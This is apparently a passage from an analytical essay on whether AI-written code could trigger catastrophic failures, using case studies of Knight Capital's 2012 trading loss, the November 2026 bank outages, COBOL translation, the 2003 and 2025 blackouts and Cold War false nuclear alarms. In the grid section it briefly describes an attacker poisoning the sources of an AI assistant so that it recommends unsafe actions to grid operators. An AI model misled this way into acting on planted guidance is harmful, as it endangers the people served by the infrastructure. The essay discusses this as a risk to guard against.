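There appears to be no public count of medical devices that contain AI-written code. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists AI-enabled devices, but that list covers products in which a machine-learning model does part of the medical work, such as reading a scan. A pump or heart monitor could contain code written by a language model and not appear on it. Programmers in many industries use language models to write code, so some of that code has probably reached hospitals, most likely first in administrative software, which is less strictly regulated.

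For most moderate-risk devices in the United States, manufacturers must show the FDA that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The riskiest devices need fuller evidence that they are safe and effective. Manufacturers must also assess what could go wrong with the software and show that they tested it. In the European Union, independent bodies assess devices above the lowest risk class. IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software, requires stricter development records when a failure could kill or seriously injure someone. These requirements generally apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

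They should make condition 3 less likely for a single device, although a manufacturer could also have a model write the tests and the records. They do less about faults that different products share. If the same model introduced the same mistake into two manufacturers' infusion pumps, each pump would go through its own review, and reviewers might not compare the two.

Hospitals also depend on a lot of software that does not need approval as a medical device. Falcon did not need it because it is general security software. A 2016 US law excluded most administrative software and many patient-record systems from the definition of a medical device. However, federal health-data rules require hospitals to keep backups and plan how to operate in an emergency.

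## Knight Capital's 45 minutes in 2012 and the safeguards of banking

On the morning of 1 August 2012, computers at Knight Capital, a New Jersey trading firm, spent 45 minutes buying and selling billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. Unlike the Microsoft and CrowdStrike failures, this one did not stop the computers. Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares and handled orders from brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E-Trade, according to AP (2013). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) gives the fullest account, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

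### A flag with two meanings

Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares traded and stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order was complete, but this did no harm because nothing used it.

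In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. Orders for the program carried a flag, a yes-or-no marker that switched the new code on. The programmers reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, intending to delete Power Peg at the same time. Over several days Knight installed the new code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth, where the flag still switched on Power Peg.

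To fill a customer's order for 500 shares, a working router might send five orders of 100 and stop. The eighth server kept sending orders of 100 because it did not register that the customer's order had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 19,000 for each order. Knight ended up holding $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

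Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and with the old code restored, the flag switched on Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

### Code that its owners had forgotten

From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". The message should have alarmed anyone who remembered Power Peg, which the firm had abandoned nine years earlier. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

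People had built up this comprehension debt without AI. The 2005 change suited the program it was meant for but broke another that nobody was thinking about. An AI model could easily make the same mistake, but one with access to the router's code could probably have taken only minutes to list everything the flag switched on.

Preventing the loss required much less understanding than repairing the fault. The SEC thought a second technician could have noticed the missed server by checking the installation. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so an automatic limit could also have stopped the router almost at once. Instead, senior staff watched the account on a screen that did not display the limits and lagged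 when trading was heavy.

### Why the market survived

The SEC had already required such limits in its 2010 market access rule, which makes brokers check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Knight's reviews had never considered that the router itself might malfunction, and the firm paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Obeying the rule would have limited the damage, but Knight did not obey it, so the rule does not explain why the damage stayed small.

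Exchanges could also pause trading in a share whose price moved too fast, a safeguard added after the flash crash of 2010. But the limits were wide for smaller companies, and pausing one share did not stop Knight's router from trading the others. Knight made up more than half the trading in 37 shares whose prices moved by over 10 percent. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six shares with the most extreme prices. The other trades stood, so Knight bore the loss and everyone else was assured that their trades were valid.

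The loss took Knight to "the edge of bankruptcy" (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). Goldman Sachs bought the unwanted shares at a discount, and within a week a group of investors put in $400 million for most of the company. Meanwhile, Knight's customers sent their orders to other firms, which ran different software. Knight merged with a competitor, Getco, the following year. Condition 4 was not met because competitors could do Knight's work and investors could absorb its loss.

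### Faults in payments and account records

These safeguards work less well outside trading. An exchange can pause trading in a share for an hour with little harm, because most investors can wait. Pausing payments is itself harmful, because it stops people from buying food or paying wages.

A bank can cancel a mistaken transaction if it finds the error while it still controls the money. In 2024 Citigroup credited $81 trillion to a customer's account instead of $280, and reversed the entry within hours. Money that has left the bank is harder to recover, and many large transfers between banks are final once they arrive. US law gives customers some protection by letting them report a wrongly recorded transfer up to 60 days after the bank sends the statement, according to UA.News' *Банки США не оголосили автоматичного повернення комісій після збоїв*.

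Outside money helps a solvent bank that cannot send payments. In November 1985 a software fault stopped the Bank of New York from delivering government bonds to buyers, though it still had to pay for incoming bonds. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent it more than $20 billion overnight. But a loan does not help a bank work out what its customers' balances should be.

Limits on orders carry over best to banking, since a bank can block any payment or total that is absurdly large. These limits would miss a program that made millions of small, plausible mistakes. If it did so for months, the bank's backups would contain the mistakes too. Banks reconcile their accounts by comparing separate records of the same transactions, which should expose many such errors unless the same faulty program produced both records.

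### The bank outages of November 2026

JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, had trouble processing transactions on Monday 16 November 2026, three days after the nationwide ground stop. According to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*, the bank has more than 86 million customers, and some could not use cash machines or complete transactions in branches. Complaints began to rise at about 10 a.m. in New York, and transactions were normal again by about 6:30 p.m.

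JPMorgan blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", meaning computers it runs itself. An FBI official traced the fault to software the bank had released that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Actualidad RT's *Los bancos se apresuran a blindarse por temor a una oleada* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the bank had to withdraw a faulty update to its central computers. Unlike Knight, JPMorgan seems to have undone its change safely.

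Customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and U.S. Bank complained too, and many reports described outages at all of them. But U.S. Bank and PNC said they had no direct problem, according to IBTimes UK's *US Bank Outages*. JPMorgan said other banks' payments slowed only when JPMorgan was a party to them (Veiga, 2026, *What to know about the online banking delays affecting major US banks*). Zelle, which sends money between banks, was also working. One bank's failure can disrupt many payments because each payment involves both the payer's bank and the recipient's. If a bank held a fifth of all accounts and people paid one another at random, it would be involved in 36 percent of payments. The other 64 percent would go through, so the failure would affect many people without cascading.

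Senator Warner attributed the November failures to hurried security fixes, and Brian Moynihan, the chief executive of Bank of America, gave the same explanation for the bank outages in an interview reported by Betz (2026) in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. His bank had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors fixing flaws that an Anthropic model had exposed, according to Forlini (2026) in *'A failure of implementation'*. JPMorgan's public statements mention only a bug. None of these accounts identifies AI-written code as a cause.

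Emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, according to a security executive quoted in Khaleej Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Americans to think of the patches as a vaccine that may leave a sore arm (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*), but vaccines go through trials first. The Khaleej Times article also reports that attackers are known to have exploited only 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026. If banks knew in advance which flaws attackers would exploit, they could take the time to test most fixes fully.

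On 2 December Wells Fargo customers reported that they could not log in or make payments. If such failures become common, a bank's ability to repair its own systems will matter more. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, which supports internet infrastructure, told Bloomberg that the loss of mid-level technology staff had left many companies fragile.

### Translating COBOL

Many banks still run their core accounts on COBOL, a programming language from 1959, and the people who know those programs are retiring. Since 2023, IBM has sold an AI tool that translates COBOL into Java, a newer language. Morgan Stanley told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that its own tool had processed nine million lines of old code that year. The tool describes the code in plain English, and programmers then write the new version. Used this way, AI could reduce comprehension debt, because programmers have to read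 the description and think about it. There appears to be no public figure for how much AI-written or AI-translated code now handles live payments.

Translating a COBOL program into another language can introduce small errors. When a COBOL program stores an amount with two decimal places, it drops any further digits unless the programmer asks for rounding. Interest of $1.239 becomes $1.23, but a translated program that rounds would pay $1.24. If a bank had 50 million accounts and paid interest daily, about half of them would receive an extra cent, which would cost the bank about $250,000 a day.

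The bank can catch this by running both programs on the same transactions and comparing the balances. Translation is therefore safer than writing a new system, because the old program supplies the expected answers. The comparison cannot check situations that never arise while it runs, such as interest on a leap day. A faithful translation also keeps old faults. A model that translated Knight's router line by line would have kept Power Peg and its broken counter.

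In 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new system over a weekend, without using AI. The data arrived intact, but the system did not work properly, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December, about eight months later. Other banks kept working during that time. If many banks used the same AI model to replace their core systems within the same few years, many of them might fail together.

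### What supervisors have said

Supervisors have worried for some time about firms relying on the same suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that flaws in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that a failure at one of the few AI suppliers they rely on could disrupt many of them at once. In November 2025 European regulators named 19 technology suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as critical to finance, which makes them subject to direct oversight.

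In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a guide for its examiners titled *Super Intelligence* (2026), the Trump administration's term for AI. The guide creates no new requirements. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that coding assistants may deserve stricter treatment because they can affect customer accounts or live systems. Another firm's summary, Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), adds that testing an AI system once may not be enough when a supplier can change it later. Both points concern AI that a bank is using, so a payments program that a model wrote last year, and that now runs without the model, could easily get less attention.

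The OCC and the Treasury called banks within minutes of the JPMorgan outage, and the OCC's head, Jonathan Gould, described the outage as "an isolated incident". FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress in early December that the Fed works closely with banks to understand how they use AI to find and patch flaws.

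On the day of the JPMorgan outage, Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, warned of a different danger. He said AI agents acting for customers could move deposits at the first sign of trouble, so that a bank run unfolds in minutes. An agent might treat a software outage as such a sign. Regulators asked banks that day to tell customers not to panic, but an agent might move the money before the customer had read the message.

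### How long an economy can run without electronic payments

Canada lost much of its payment system for about a day in July 2022. A mistake during a network upgrade at the telecommunications company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers and Interac, which runs the country's debit card network. Debit payments stopped nationwide. Shops with another internet connection could still take credit cards, and people used cash. The outage ended before most households ran short of anything, and Interac later added a second network supplier.

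The best evidence on longer failures comes from Ireland, where a labour dispute closed the main banks from May to November 1970. The economist Antoin Murphy found that people kept writing cheques although no bank could clear them. Shopkeepers and publicans accepted cheques from customers they knew and passed them on as payment, and the economy kept growing. But people were used to cash and paper, some smaller banks stayed open, and people expected the closed banks to reopen with their records intact.

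A modern city would start from a worse position, since many people carry no cash and buy food from strangers. Authorities in several European countries advise households to keep enough cash for about three days. The Week's *How you can prepare in case of another bank outage* passes on similar advice to Americans and suggests opening an account at a second bank. After those three days, people would depend on credit. Supermarkets could record what customers took, employers could pay wages later, and a government could guarantee the debts. If power and telephones still worked, a rich country could probably keep people fed this way for several weeks, at great cost, and perhaps longer if it had prepared. A power cut would be harder to manage because it would also stop the tills and cash machines.

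Losing the records would be worse than losing the means of payment, because shopkeepers will extend credit during a payment outage if they expect the debts to be settled. A bank that lost one day's records could restore the previous day's copy and ask customers and other banks to help fill the gap. If many banks found that their balances had been wrong for months, a government might have to declare the balances on a chosen date valid and correct them later. Many people would lose money unfairly, but the food, fuel and workers would still be there.

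## The 2003 North American blackout and what depends on electricity

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost electricity. Some went without it for four days, and estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The blackout had several causes, including a software fault in an Ohio control room, and none was an attack. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes these causes almost minute by minute.

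### The alarms stop

FirstEnergy, the electricity company for the Cleveland and Akron area, monitored its lines through a computerized control system. No operator can follow thousands of readings at once, so an alarm program compared them with safe limits and warned operators when something went wrong. Shortly after 2:14 p.m. the program got stuck while processing one alarm. New readings piled up, and at 2:41 the server running the program failed. The backup server took over its work, including the stuck program, and failed 13 minutes later.

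The rest of the control system mostly kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. FirstEnergy's operators could have checked the lines screen by screen if they had known to. But the system had no way to alert them that the alarm program had failed, so they assumed all was well.

The company's computer staff knew more than its control room operators because they received automatic pages when the servers failed. They restarted the main server by 3:08 p.m. and saw that its programs were running, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were back, and the alarm program was still frozen. A neighbouring company, American Electric Power, phoned at 2:32 and 3:19 about a shared line that had briefly disconnected, but FirstEnergy's operators trusted their own screens and saw no problem. An operator first told the computer staff at 3:42 that "we've got something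 seriously sick".

### How the lines failed

A high-voltage line sags as it heats up, so companies have to keep trees well below it. At 3:05 p.m. a FirstEnergy line carrying only 44 percent of its rated load touched an overgrown tree and short-circuited. Protective relays, which detect faults, disconnected the line, and its power shifted to other lines. A second line hit a tree at 3:32 and a third disconnected for good at 3:41, both still within their ratings. The extra load then shifted to smaller lines, and 16 of those failed too.

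At 4:05:57 a relay disconnected another large line, Sammis–Star, although it had not touched anything. The line was carrying more than 120 percent of its rating at low voltage, which the relay could not distinguish from a short circuit. After that, people could no longer stop the cascade. Power surged around Lake Erie through Pennsylvania, New York and Ontario, and by 4:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The relays spread the blackout, but they also protected lines and generators from damage, which is largely why engineers could restart them so soon.

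Shedding some load early could have stopped the cascade, as in Microsoft's gateway. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed could have averted the blackout, which eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding, and its operators did not shed load manually.

### How much of it was software

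The alarm failure belongs to only one of the task force's four groups of causes, FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own system. The other three were that FirstEnergy had failed to study how vulnerable the Cleveland area was, that it had let trees grow too close to its lines, and that the regional organizations overseeing the grid could not diagnose the trouble in time. One of those organizations had an analysis tool that gave no reliable answer for much of the afternoon because it lacked data about a failed line elsewhere in Ohio.

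The operators had learned on the job, without simulators or formal training for emergencies. The reliability standards came from the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body that could not enforce them, and investigators found seven violations of them. Poor tree trimming also caused a common-mode failure by disabling three lines that should have backed one another up. FirstEnergy trimmed on a five-year cycle, which was normal in the industry.

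With working alarms, the operators would have had an hour between the first line's failure and the loss of Sammis–Star. It is less clear that they would have used it well. After the 3:42 call they still had 24 minutes, and they neither declared an emergency nor shed load, although they were still working out which lines they had lost. The alarm failure was probably necessary for the blackout, but without the trees it would have caused trouble at only one company.

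### Eight weeks to find the fault

The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) describes the search for the fault. About half a dozen people at GE Energy, which made the control system, went through roughly a million lines of code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. To reproduce the failure, they had to add delays that slowed the program down while they fed it alarms. After about eight weeks they found a race condition, a mistake that makes a program's result depend on the exact timing of its processes. Here, two processes could write to the same data at once if they overlapped within a few milliseconds. This happened on 14 August, and the corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

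The defect had not appeared in three million hours of operation. GE's Mike Unum doubted that more testing would have revealed it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, thought the makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on designing reliable software. Tools that check code against a formal description, like the one AWS showed in 2026, may be better than testing at finding such defects, because they don't have to reproduce the exact timing that triggers them.

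GE sent a correction to more than 100 utilities that used the system, none of which had reported the failure. If the defect struck at random once in three million hours, the chance that any of 99 other utilities would suffer it within the same day would be about one in 1,300. A shared defect therefore causes a common-mode failure only if something triggers it everywhere at once, as CrowdStrike's new rule did. For a race condition, the trigger might be a storm that sets off many alarms across a continent.

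The eight-week search for the fault did not prolong the blackout. FirstEnergy got its alarms back early on 15 August, long before anyone understood the fault, by shutting down and restarting the whole control system. Operators can therefore sometimes restore a service that runs on code nobody understands, which weakens the link between conditions 2 and 5. Restarting works for a defect that depends on rare timing, but it would not help if the fault came back every time the program started, as it did on many of the computers running Falcon.

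### Deaths in New York and Spain

Official counts of blackout deaths include those with an obvious link, such as deaths in a fire started by a candle. In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated the total number of extra deaths in New York City, using data from 1987 to 2005 and a statistical model that allowed for weather, season and long-term trends. They found about 90 extra deaths during the blackout, with accidental deaths up 122 percent and deaths from disease up 25 percent. The figure for accidents is very uncertain, with a range of 28 to 287 percent. Mortality stayed slightly high for the rest of August, so the blackout did not just bring forward deaths that would have happened within days.

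*Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a later review, lists possible reasons, including the strain of managing without lifts and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies. It was also a hot day. *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, by Prezant, Clair and colleagues, reports more emergency calls for breathing and heart problems, and more hospital visits by people whose breathing devices had stopped.

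On 28 April 2025 a blackout cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain over three days (range 28 to 300), while officials had counted seven. More than half of the extra deaths were among women aged 85 and over. The study found no clear increase in Portugal, and over a full week the increase in Spain was too small to distinguish from zero, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days early. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain, with a range that included zero.

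The blackout killed about 11 of every million New York residents. If the whole world lost power for a day and people died at that rate, about 90,000 would die, less than 1% of the ten million deaths that usually define a global catastrophe. To meet condition 6, a blackout would have to last long enough for the daily death rate to climb as supplies ran out.

### What stops, hour by hour

The Iberian blackout had no software fault like Ohio's. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, blames many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power stations in Spain that disconnected. As the voltage rose, generators disconnected to avoid damage, which raised it further. According to the trade site Digital Substation, the cascade took about 90 seconds and cut off all demand in Spain and Portugal. The effects on other services depend much more on how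 long the power is off than on why it failed. The times below are typical but vary a good deal from place to place.

| Time without power | What stops | What usually still works |
|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Lifts, traffic lights, electric trains, card terminals, petrol pumps, water pumps in tall buildings | Hospitals on generators, telephone networks on batteries, water that flows by gravity |
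| 2 to 8 hours | Many mobile phone masts, medical devices at home | Battery radios, cash, hospitals |
| 8 to 24 hours | Water and sewage pumps without generators, refrigeration | Hospitals, some telephone exchanges |
| 1 to 4 days | Generators that nobody has refuelled | Gravity-fed water, dry food, fuel already in vehicles |

*Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents* notes that the 2003 blackout disrupted water pumping in buildings of more than six floors and stopped lifts, stranding residents in their apartments. If a city's main pumps also stop, pressure in the pipes drops and dirty water can seep in. Cleveland and Detroit told residents to boil their water.

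In the 2003 blackout, nearly 346,000 telephone customers lost their dial tone and many emergency medical workers could not start up life-saving equipment, according to a state review reported in Electricity Forum's *New York's Grid Not at Fault in Blackout*. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal, mobile service failed in many places within hours as batteries ran down.

A blackout stops electronic payments in shops. During the Iberian blackout, many shops took only cash or closed. Banks' data centres have generators, so the account records were safe.

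Hospitals keep working longer, but they receive more patients. In New York City, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. When a home ventilator's battery runs out, its user needs a hospital with a working generator. Condition 4 describes this kind of spread.

Nearly all these fallbacks depend on diesel, and delivering it requires electric pumps, working telephones and drivers who can get to work. Suppose a region has 1,000 generators, each with a tank that holds two days of fuel, and 50 tanker trucks that can each make six deliveries a day. The generators need 500 deliveries a day and get 300, so once the original fuel is gone only 600 can keep running. Officials would have to choose which ones, probably without telephones. Neither blackout lasted long enough to test refueling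 over a wide area.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls that start them. After a total collapse, operators have to do a black start, beginning with a station that can start without the grid, usually a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel engine or batteries. That station powers a line to the next, and operators reconnect customers in small blocks, because supply and demand have to match from second to second. If they reconnect too many at once, the generators slow down and disconnect, and the operators may have to begin again. They can join two restarted areas only when the alternating currents on both sides are in step.

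New York had an advantage in restoring power because a western part of the state, supplied largely by the hydroelectric stations at Niagara and St. Lawrence, had kept running, serving about a fifth of the state's demand. *Blackout August 14, 2003 Final Report* (2005), from NYISO, the company that runs the state's grid, describes the trouble operators still had. They ordered a black start at the Gilboa hydroelectric station at 4:27 p.m. The units started, but operators could not connect them until about 7 p.m. because the voltages did not match and an instrument for comparing the two sides was erratic.

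At 6:02 p.m. operators tried and failed to reconnect with the neighbouring grid to the south. Fifty minutes later an automatic relay at another site made the connection without the people working on the problem noticing. By midnight about 40 percent of demand was back. The next morning demand grew faster than power stations could restart, so operators temporarily cut 300 megawatts of demand again. Everyone had power by 10:30 p.m., about 30 hours after the collapse. Ontario restored its system in about the same time, but according to *Blackout 2003*, by the province's grid operator, IESO, the state of emergency lasted until 22 August while power stations returned to full production.

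Spain and Portugal lost all power, yet they recovered faster. Restoration took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025), from ACER, the EU's agency for energy regulators, attributes the recovery to hydroelectric and other power stations and to the grid connections with France and Morocco.

In both cases engineers had undamaged equipment, neighbouring grids that still worked and enough battery power to communicate. Without those, a restart could take weeks. The clearest danger is losing large transformers, because manufacturers build them to order and delivery can take a year or more. A software fault that stops protective relays from disconnecting transformers could let them burn out, while one that only hides the grid's condition from operators leaves them intact. A defect shared by many relays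 would therefore be worse than the one in Ohio, even if it cut power to fewer homes at first.

Restarting a grid also gets harder the longer it takes, because backup power runs out. EU rules require at least 24 hours of backup power for the substations that matter most for a restart and for grid operators' own voice links. After that, crews might have to carry generators to substations one at a time. Black-start stations can fail too. During a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas grid came within about five minutes of total collapse, and many of its black-start stations had broken down or run short of fuel. The grid's operator said that a collapse could have left people without power for weeks or months.

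If only the control software is broken, people can work around it. In December 2015 hackers disconnected parts of Ukraine's grid. The attack was deliberate, so it falls outside the claim, but the repair is relevant. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. This would be harder for a company that had cut its field staff or replaced its manual switches.

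### AI-written code and the rules for grids

There appears to be no public figure for how much grid control code AI has written. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of advanced AI in critical infrastructure, warn that organizations are adopting AI faster than they are learning to check it. This includes unapproved use, in which staff use public AI tools for tasks such as writing code or troubleshooting without any review. In their main example, an attacker corrupts the sources of an AI assistant that advises grid operators, and the assistant recommends an unsafe action that looks reasonable. An outdated manual could mislead the assistant in the same way, as an outdated wiki page misled an Amazon engineer.

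Grid software changes slowly, and AI has sped up work on older programs least, so AI-written code is probably less common in control rooms than in online shops. It is most likely to arrive through suppliers, whose programmers use the same AI tools as other programmers, and through small scripts that engineers write to move data between systems.

After the blackout, the United States made NERC's standards mandatory, with fines for violations. Companies must now keep trees away from major lines and maintain a plan for restarting the grid. They must also test changes to their most important control systems before installing them, and operators must receive a notice if their alarm program fails. These rules apply equally to code written by people and by AI. Testing would probably have missed the Ohio defect, but under the alarm rule the operators would have learned within minutes that their alarms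 had failed. Rules like the alarm rule are better suited to code that nobody understands, because they allow for faults that testing misses.

### Old, varied and isolated

Grids may be less exposed than other systems to a disaster caused by AI-generated code, because their software tends to be old, differs between companies and has no connection to ordinary updates. FirstEnergy's control system dated from 1995 and had its last major update in 1998, so a model could not have recently introduced an error into it. But the defect was in the old code, and FirstEnergy had already decided to replace the system. Replacing a system brings in a large amount of new code at once.

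When utilities run different software, one can notice trouble that another misses. American Electric Power's equipment was working, so its staff could see what FirstEnergy's could not. But this variety did little to stop the blackout from spreading, since power surges through a line whatever software its owner runs. New York's operators had no warning and lost four fifths of their demand because of trouble several hundred miles away. Physical separation between grids does more to limit a blackout. Quebec, which operates its own system and connects to its neighbours through special links, kept its power and helped New York restart. North America, Europe, India and China have separate grids, so no single electrical cascade can black out the world.

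Schneier (2003), in *Blaster and the Great Blackout*, notes that the computers controlling power generation and delivery were isolated from the internet. The Blaster worm, which infected more than a million Windows computers that week, did not reach them, and the alarms failed anyway. Isolation keeps out attackers and faulty updates, but it can't remove a defect in the original software, and it slows the delivery of corrections.

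The newest parts of the grid are much less isolated. Home solar panels, batteries and car chargers contain software that manufacturers update over the internet, often without the electricity company's involvement. Solar panels, for example, need inverters to convert their current into the kind that homes use. In 2015 Enphase, a maker of solar equipment, remotely changed the settings of about 800,000 small inverters on the Hawaiian island of Oahu in a single day. The continental European grid keeps enough reserves to survive the sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts. If a faulty update switched off a million home inverters there at midday, each producing five kilowatts, the grid would lose 5,000 megawatts. Automatic load shedding might well contain that loss, though with local blackouts. But these devices run recent code that changes often, and many come from the same few manufacturers, so they meet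 conditions 1 and 3 more easily than any control room.

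## False nuclear alarms and the software of defence

When software failed in the grid, hospitals and banks, people had hours or days to restore service. A military warning system can do harm while it is still running. If it shows an attack that is not happening, leaders may have only minutes to decide whether to fire back, and nobody can recall a nuclear missile once it is launched. A false alarm could therefore lead to catastrophe without conditions 4 and 5, even if the failure does not spread to other services and is repaired quickly.

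A leader who retaliated after a false alarm would intend to destroy targets, but only because they mistakenly believed the enemy had fired first. The claim covers such a war, since neither an attacker nor a hostile AI would have started it.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), which followed an investigation for the US Senate, describes the American system. Satellites looked for the heat of a rocket motor, and ground radars then tracked the missile. A Soviet land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine could take less. The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), inside a mountain in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon's command centre, a backup site and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and some radars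 also sent data directly to all four command posts.

Officers discussed doubtful signals in conference calls. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine calls and another 78 about signals that might have been a threat to North America. They escalated to a "threat assessment conference" with senior commanders four times between October 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever called the highest-level conference, which would have included the president.

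### Test data on a live display

Early on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass missile attack. The cause was a simulated attack that had entered the live warning system, according to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter, which accompanies Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. Brown wrote that commanders judged the alarm false in under six minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft without him aboard.

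Other accounts are less reassuring. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, later a defense secretary, who wrote that a military aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Another Archive summary reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after screens showed 1,400 missiles. That is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes, and Brown had a reason to present the system as sound.

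NORAD had been testing software on the computers that handled live warnings. It had earlier asked for a separate test computer but did not get the money. After the alarm, the government spent $16 million on a separate test site, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

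The Soviet Union had already made a similar mistake. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a demonstration for a visiting party official at a radar site in January 1978. The commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and command centres up to the General Staff received a false alarm of a Chinese attack. An army command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the reported missiles would have landed.

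### Twos instead of zeros

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine missiles heading for the United States, and the count soon jumped to 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. A few minutes later the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for the first 12 minutes, then 200 missiles, and then 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screen never showed an attack.

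NORAD constantly sent filler messages to check that its lines were open. They had the same format as a real warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in a communications computer replaced zeros with twos at random, so 000 could become 200 or 002. NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending to everyone else because their own screen received its data by another route.

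Officers at all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the posts' displays showed different attacks, and the numbers did not change as they would in a real one. Even so, the threat conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, by which time a real missile could have landed. The duty officer had called it partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. But in an example of what Perrow called tight coupling, the call also prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post, which took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat.

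NORAD changed its software to catch the error if it recurred. When NORAD tried to reproduce the error on 6 June, false missiles appeared again despite the change. SAC's crews started their engines once more, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. Brown told Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real one.

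The chip was hardware, but GAO also blamed "insufficient software checks" on outgoing messages. NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than 10 million instructions, and the Air Force had built it on standard military computers that did not suit the work.

The missing check can be simple. The sender could add up the digits in each message and put the total at the end, so the message 000 would carry the total 0. If a faulty chip changed the message to 200, its digits would add up to 2 instead of 0, and the receiver would reject it without having to know which part had failed. NORAD added a more powerful check of this kind, along with a display of its outgoing messages and a filler format without missile numbers. False events had still not stopped by 1985, when GAO also reported that the software was difficult to change.

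### Sunlight on high clouds

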